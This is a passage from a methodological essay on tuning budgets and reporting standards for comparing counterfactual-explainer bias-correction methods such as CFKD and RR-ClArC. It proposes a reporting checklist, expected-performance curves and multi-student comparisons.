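With DiDAE, generating the 10,200 counterfactuals of the worked budget would take about 12 minutes on Blond and 8 hours on Camelyon17. The bottleneck would be the human teacher, who would need 12.5 hours to judge them all. But each DiDAE counterfactual comes from a known direction, so the teacher can judge each direction once, from a collage of examples, and apply that answer to all its counterfactuals. On Squares, this worked as well as an oracle that judged every image (a gain of 80.1%, against 79.2% for the oracle). On Blond, the gain fell from 32.7% to 20.9%, probably because hair colour and sex were harder to separate into clean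 directions.

The faster explainers also shift the tuning effort to new choices:

| Explainer | New choices | Work after a change |
|---|---|---|
| DiDAE | Type and size of the dictionary | Seconds to fit the simpler dictionaries, then new counterfactuals |
| DiDAE | Inversion and its number of steps | New counterfactuals |
| DiDAE | Foundation model and generator | Usually a new generator and dictionary |
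| SCE-LITE-HQ | Pretrained generator, image resolution and starting noise | New counterfactuals |
| SCE-LITE-HQ | Source of the gradients | New counterfactuals, and sometimes a new surrogate |

Some of these choices use information that the other methods lack. For Blond, Bender and colleagues fitted DiDAE's dictionary to labels for hair colour and sex, and sex is the confounder. For Squares, they trained the underlying network on the true brightness of the square and the background. A dictionary fitted without labels did almost as well on Squares (78.2% against 79.2%), but it used the same network. DiDAE therefore uses confounder labels on these two datasets, and a fair budget should count them.

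The choice of generator may matter more than any setting of the search. Bender and colleagues found that a generator trained from scratch on about 1,000 tissue images did not produce usable detail, so they adapted PathLDM, a model already trained on pathology images. SCE-LITE-HQ also uses PathLDM and reached a gain of 47.9% on Camelyon17, compared with 22.2% for SCE in the same study. Delzer and Bender had trained their diffusion model on the small biased dataset itself. That could explain why CFKD failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, though the same approach worked on the symmetric version. For the asymmetric version, trying a pretrained generator would be a better first step than tuning SCE's step size.

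Neither paper shows how the explainers compare after equal tuning. Zeid and Bender say they optimised the rival explainers' settings but give no ranges or number of trials. Their Camelyon17 gains for ACE, DiME and FastDiME match those in the earlier SCE paper to the decimal, which suggests that at least these scores come from the same runs. In the DiDAE paper, Bender and colleagues used the rivals' published defaults, gave every explainer the same number of counterfactuals and ran no search for CFKD's retraining settings. They repeated DiDAE four times on each dataset, but ran SCE only once on Blond and Camelyon17 because one SCE run took days. DiDAE's gain on Camelyon17 was 35.0% with a standard deviation of 10 points, so its lead over the 22.2% from SCE's single run is uncertain.

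With DiDAE, CFKD could get as many full trials as RR-ClArC. On Blond, 60 trials with 4,000 counterfactuals each would take under five GPU-hours plus retraining, about as long as P-ClArC's full grid. Nobody has published a comparison that gives CFKD this many trials. Bender and colleagues compare DiDAE with Group DRO, DFR, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC on Squares, but the gains for the other four methods match the scores from the 2025 CFKD paper to within a tenth of a point. Those four results therefore probably come from the old searches, and DiDAE's from a single configuration.

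## What to report so that readers can check the ranking

Readers of the CFKD papers have to match scores to the decimal to tell which results probably come from the same runs. A published log with one row per trial would make this unnecessary and let readers compare the methods at any tuning budget, with almost no extra work for the researchers. But a log can't show how the ranking would change with a different faulty classifier (the "student"), so a comparison also needs several students per dataset.

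### The checklist

Dodge and colleagues ended their 2019 paper with a checklist for reporting experimental results. It extends one that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, introduced in 2018 and required for every submission in 2019. For any result, they ask for the hardware, the average running time, the data splits, the validation score corresponding to each test score, and the code. For a hyperparameter search, they also ask for the range of each hyperparameter, the best configuration, the number of trials, how performance depends on that number, and how the researchers chose and compared values.

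They then checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a conference on language processing, and none reported everything. Of these papers, 92% reported the data splits and 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of configurations tried and 8% the search ranges.

The table below adapts their list to explainer-based correction. The last column marks a minimum set, which needs no extra training runs.

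| What to report | Why readers need it | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Every setting, its range and how the search drew values from it, including the explainer's settings | The range alone can reverse a ranking | Yes |
| Source of each default value and the datasets behind it | A default can contain someone else's tuning | Yes |
| Trials started, failed and discarded, including preliminary ones | Without the failures, a method looks easier to tune than it is | Yes |
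| Time per trial, set-up time and hardware | Readers can convert trials into time | Yes |
| Number of labels and judgements, and hours of human work | An oracle or a clustering tool can hide this work | Yes |
| Selection score and the number of images per group behind it | Readers can estimate how much luck affected the choice | Yes |
| Selected configuration for each dataset | Others can reuse it and see whether it carries over | Yes |
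| Validation and test score of every trial | Readers can draw the budget curve themselves | Yes |
| Who implemented and tuned each method | Developers start with experience that no trial count includes | Yes |
| Result with default settings | It separates the method's contribution from the search's | If already run |
| Results for several students and splits | They show whether the ranking depends on one classifier | No |

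Failed trials need a score, and the uncorrected student's score is the natural choice, because a user whose correction fails can keep the old model. Suppose the uncorrected student has an AGA of 51%, and 15 of 20 trials finish with an average AGA of 75% while the other five crash. Leaving out the crashes gives an expected score of 75% for a single trial, while counting them at 51% gives 69%.

The entry on who tuned each method has no natural unit, but readers can at least learn from a sentence such as "one of CFKD's developers chose these values" that past experience influenced the choice.

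### Performance against budget

A table of final scores gives one point per method. Dodge and colleagues recommend plotting the expected best validation score against the number of trials instead. When validation AGA depends on a few minority images, a more useful plot shows the test AGA of the configuration that validation would have selected, which can be computed from the log.

Sort the *B* recorded trials from the lowest to the highest validation score, and let *Aⱼ* be the test AGA of trial *j* in that order. If a researcher had run only *n* of these trials, chosen at random, the probability of selecting trial *j* would have been

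wⱼ = C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(B, n)

where *C(a, b)* is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The formula holds because the other *n* − 1 trials must all come from the *j* − 1 trials with lower validation scores. The expected test AGA is then the sum of wⱼ · Aⱼ over all trials. Tang and colleagues use the same weights in their unbiased estimate, but multiply them by validation scores.

In an invented example, four trials have validation scores of 70, 75, 80 and 85 and test scores of 62, 70, 74 and 66.

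| Trials | Expected best validation AGA | Expected test AGA of the selected configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.5 | 68.0 |
| 2 | 81.7 | 69.3 |
| 3 | 83.8 | 68.0 |
| 4 | 85.0 | 66.0 |

The validation curve keeps rising, but the test curve peaks at two trials. A reader who saw only the validation curve would conclude that this method needs more tuning.

These weights assume that the trials are a random sample. Delzer and Bender used grid search, but if a grid is complete, the formula gives exactly what random subsets of it would have achieved on average. The formula doesn't work for an adaptive search, in which each trial depends on the earlier ones. For that kind of search, the researcher can plot the best score so far after each trial and repeat the whole search a few times to show the variation.

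A curve is least reliable at its right-hand end, where the budget approaches the number of recorded trials. With 60 recorded trials, the unbiased estimate for a budget of 60 puts 100% of the weight on the best trial, which may have been lucky. The original estimate by Dodge and colleagues gives that trial 64%, so it comes out too low. In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared three estimators and found that the unbiased one varied most from sample to sample. The two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which of two models was better.

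Tang and colleagues are right that the original estimate is too low, but removing the bias doesn't necessarily make a comparison more reliable. The choice between the two estimates matters little when the budget is much smaller than the number of recorded trials. With a budget of ten out of 60 trials, for example, the best trial has a weight of 17% in one estimate and 15% in the other. It is therefore sensible to record many more trials than the largest budget on the plot, and to publish the log so that readers can use either estimate.

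A curve also needs a measure of uncertainty. Dodge and colleagues suggest shading one standard deviation on either side, cut off at the highest and lowest scores observed. This band shows how much the result of a single search would vary, but only for one student. Drawing one curve per student would show whether the methods keep the same ranking when the classifier changes.

The horizontal axis can show trials or time, and the two plots look very different for these methods. On a time axis, P-ClArC's curve would end before CFKD's began. The accompanying text should state the range over which a ranking holds, for example "P-ClArC leads up to 20 trials, and the order is unclear from 20 to 60".

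### Students, splits and seeds

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much scores change for reasons unrelated to the method. On five tasks, including image classification, image segmentation and text classification, they retrained a model 200 times for each source of randomness while holding everything else fixed. The choice of training examples caused the most variance. The starting weights generally caused less than half as much, even though researchers most often change only those weights when they repeat an experiment.

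One study ran 20 independent hyperparameter searches with each of three search methods, at up to 200 trials per search. On average, the search caused about as much variance in scores as the starting weights did. Two researchers who follow the same tuning procedure can therefore end up with different scores.

Readers of Delzer and Bender's comparison can estimate the uncertainty that comes from the draw of test images, but not the variation between students, because the comparison uses only one student per dataset version. If accuracy is 80% in every group, the draw of test images gives AGA a standard deviation of about 1 point on Squares, 0.3 points on the smile data and at least 3 points on Follicles.

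Running each correction again with new random seeds would not solve this. Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of an average over *k* runs that share some fixed element, such as the student:

variance of the average = V/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρ · V

*V* is the variance of a single run, and ρ is the average correlation between runs, caused by what they share. Adding runs shrinks only the first term. Suppose a single run has a standard deviation of 4.5 points and ρ is 0.5. Averaging ten runs on the same student reduces the standard deviation to 3.3 points, and no number of runs would reduce it below about 3.2. If the ten runs were independent, it would fall to 1.4.

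The figure of 4.5 points is a rough guess. It converts the 10-point standard deviation of CFKD's gain with DiDAE on Camelyon17 into AGA, for a student that starts at 55.3%. If both methods in a comparison vary this much, a simple one-sided test at the 5% level needs the following lead:

| Students per dataset | Lead needed | CFKD's six wins with at least that lead over the runner-up |
|---|---|---|
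| 1 | 10.5 points | 2 |
| 5 | 4.7 points | 4 |
| 10 | 3.3 points | 5 |

The last column assumes that the average leads would not change. The thresholds may be too strict, because all methods correct the same students, so some of the variation cancels out when comparing methods. Papers should therefore publish results per student, so that readers can compare the methods on each student.

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend such a paired comparison. They estimate the probability that method A beats method B as the share of repeats that A wins, and compute a 95% interval by resampling the pairs. They consider A better if the lower end is above 50%, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, and the upper end is above 75%, which means the advantage could be large enough to matter. If CFKD beat RR-ClArC with nine out of ten students, the interval would run from 70% to 100% and CFKD would pass.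 With seven out of ten, the interval would start at 40% and CFKD would fail.

In simulations, this test missed about 30% of meaningful improvements and reported a false one about 5% of the time. Comparing single runs and requiring a lead as large as a typical published improvement missed about 75% and reported a false one about 10% of the time.

Repeating a full search of *T* trials for each of *k* students takes *k* × *T* runs. A faster design tunes once, reuses the configuration for the other students, and takes only *k* + *T* runs. For 100 repeats, Bouthillier and colleagues needed 1,070 hours with the full design and 21 with the faster one. The faster design became much more precise when they varied every source of randomness except the search, including the data and the starting weights. It was then as precise as 100 full repeats on some tasks, but only as precise as two full repeats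 on others.

Tuning on one student and reusing the settings for the others would probably favour CFKD, because a λ chosen for one student may suit the next one badly, whereas CFKD's default settings were not chosen for any of these students. P-ClArC's grid and RR-ClArC's staged search take only a few hours each, so there is little reason not to repeat them for each student.

New splits are also worth the effort. In the symmetric datasets, each minority group has ten images outside the test set, so there are 45 ways to choose the two used for validation. CelebA is large enough to draw a new set of 1,000 images each time. Follicles is too small for this, so a researcher would have to divide the same images differently.

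### Conclusions that survive another search space

Even a complete log covers only the values that someone chose to search. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) observe that method A can look better than method B when one range of settings is searched, and worse when another is. They propose that the procedure for drawing conclusions from search results should have its own guarantees.

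Cooper and colleagues' procedure combines a set of permitted searches with a rule for drawing conclusions from their logs. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) illustrates how the choice of searches can mislead us by imagining an evil demon who chooses them and shows us only the logs. If the demon could have led us to the opposite conclusion by choosing other permitted searches, we have no good reason to believe the one we reached. Cooper and colleagues proved that a modified random search protects against a demon with limited computing time, and they also tested it in experiments.

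CFKD beats RR-ClArC on average with SCE as its explainer, but not with ACE, DiME or FastDiME. If all four explainers are permitted, an adversary choosing the settings could therefore overturn the claim that CFKD beats RR-ClArC. The narrower claim that CFKD with SCE beats RR-ClArC avoids this objection, but nobody has searched SCE's own settings widely enough to know whether it would hold if the adversary chose those too.

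P-ClArC has a similar but smaller weakness. Deep layers often represent complex concepts best, so a researcher could reasonably search only the last three positions for the projection. On asymmetric Blond, those three positions gave the lowest test scores. P-ClArC's published score there is 77.1%, between Group DRO's 77.2% and DFR's 76.9%, so a different range of layers could easily change its rank.

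It is hard to decide which search spaces are reasonable. No sensible user would set λ to 10⁷ in every trial, but a demon allowed to do so could probably make RR-ClArC look useless. A count of flipped decisions would also rule out ACE on Squares before any retraining. A fair rule is to fix the permitted ranges in advance and exclude a value only if it fails a check that does not use test scores.

The compute needed to check the ranking under a different search range depends on whether that range lies inside the one already searched. If it does, readers can delete the log rows that fall outside it and recompute the ranking. A wider range needs new trials. Each takes minutes for RR-ClArC, but testing CFKD on ten alternative ranges with five trials each would take 1,800 GPU-hours, or 75 days on one GPU. Testing CFKD this thoroughly is impractical with SCE, though a faster explainer could make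 it feasible.

### The 2026 study against the checklist

The following table applies the checklist to Delzer and Bender's paper. They published their code, which can supply missing ranges and default values. But code usually doesn't show how many trials someone ran or discarded unless it includes the logs.

| Item | P-ClArC and RR-ClArC | Group DRO and DFR | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings and ranges | Stated for P-ClArC; partly for RR-ClArC (no spacing for λ) | Stated for the main settings | Partly: most are only in the reference code |
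| Source of defaults | Partly: reference code named, fine-tuning settings not listed | Stated for Group DRO; partly for DFR (no source for the learning rate) | Partly: code named, but not the data behind its values |
| Trials run, failed and discarded | Missing | Partly: values listed, no failures mentioned | Missing: only "several" configurations |
| Computing time and hardware | Partly: typical or relative times, no hardware | Partly: upper limit for Group DRO, no hardware | Missing |
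| Human work | Partly: manual clustering for SpRAy, no hours | Partly: the same clustering | Partly: four counterfactuals per image, judged by an oracle |
| Selection score and its data | Stated | Stated | Partly: no accuracy given for the oracle |
| Selected configurations | Partly: a few examples | Stated for DFR; partly for Group DRO | Missing |
| Score of every trial | Partly: best per layer or top 20, on some datasets | Missing for Group DRO; DFR has one configuration | Missing |
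| Who implemented and tuned | Partly: reference code, not who tuned | Partly: the same | Partly: the same |
| Result with defaults | Missing | Missing for Group DRO; stated for DFR | Partly: mostly defaults, exceptions unclear |
| Several students and splits | Missing | Missing | Missing |

Compared with the papers in the 2018 audit, this report is fairly open. Delzer and Bender describe their search ranges, explain how they selected models and show examples where the selection failed. They leave out the most information about CFKD, which ranked first. The missing oracle accuracy is a serious gap because CFKD's training data and selection score both depend on the oracle.

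The study supports some claims but not the stronger versions next to them:

| Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|
| With one student for each of nine dataset versions, CFKD with SCE and an oracle had the highest average AGA of five methods, although two of its rivals got a longer search. | CFKD is the best correction method when minority images are scarce. |
| With the settings that Delzer and Bender tried, CFKD did not improve the student on asymmetric Camelyon17. | CFKD cannot correct this kind of bias in tissue images. |

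The stronger claim in the first row would have to hold for other students, other explainers and teachers that make more mistakes. Even for the nine versions tested, the evidence is moderate. CFKD beats RR-ClArC on seven of them. If the two methods were equally good and the versions were independent, one method would win at least seven about 18% of the time. A paired t-test, which also uses the size of each lead, gives a probability of about 3% that equally good methods would show an average difference at least this large. Both calculations overstate the evidence because they treat the versions as independent, although eight of the nine come in pairs drawn from the same image collection. Delzer and Bender ask readers to treat the results as practical trends, not as an absolute ranking.

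### When full reporting costs too much

The last item in the checklist would take more time than the experiments. Running CFKD with SCE for four additional students on each of the nine versions would take about 1,300 GPU-hours, or 54 days on one GPU. Most research groups would rather spend that time on a new method.

The minimum set is small enough to report. Even with the full illustrative grids, the log for P-ClArC, RR-ClArC, Group DRO and DFR would have about 25,000 rows for all nine versions, which fits in a file of a few megabytes. A script can write each row when the trial ends. It is harder to remember to keep the preliminary and failed trials, which people often run by hand before the official search begins.

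The drawback of publishing every test score is that someone could choose the configuration with the best one for a later comparison on the same data, which would amount to tuning on the test set. Anyone who takes settings from the log for a later paper should therefore report which score they used to choose them.

If there is time to add only one thing to the minimum set, testing several students on one dataset would be more informative than a longer search on every dataset. Symmetric Squares is the easiest dataset to start with. With one counterfactual per image, running SCE on four more students would take about 36 hours on an H100, plus the time for four surrogates. The result would give a first estimate of how much CFKD's score depends on the student, though that estimate would probably be too low for real photographs and tissue images.
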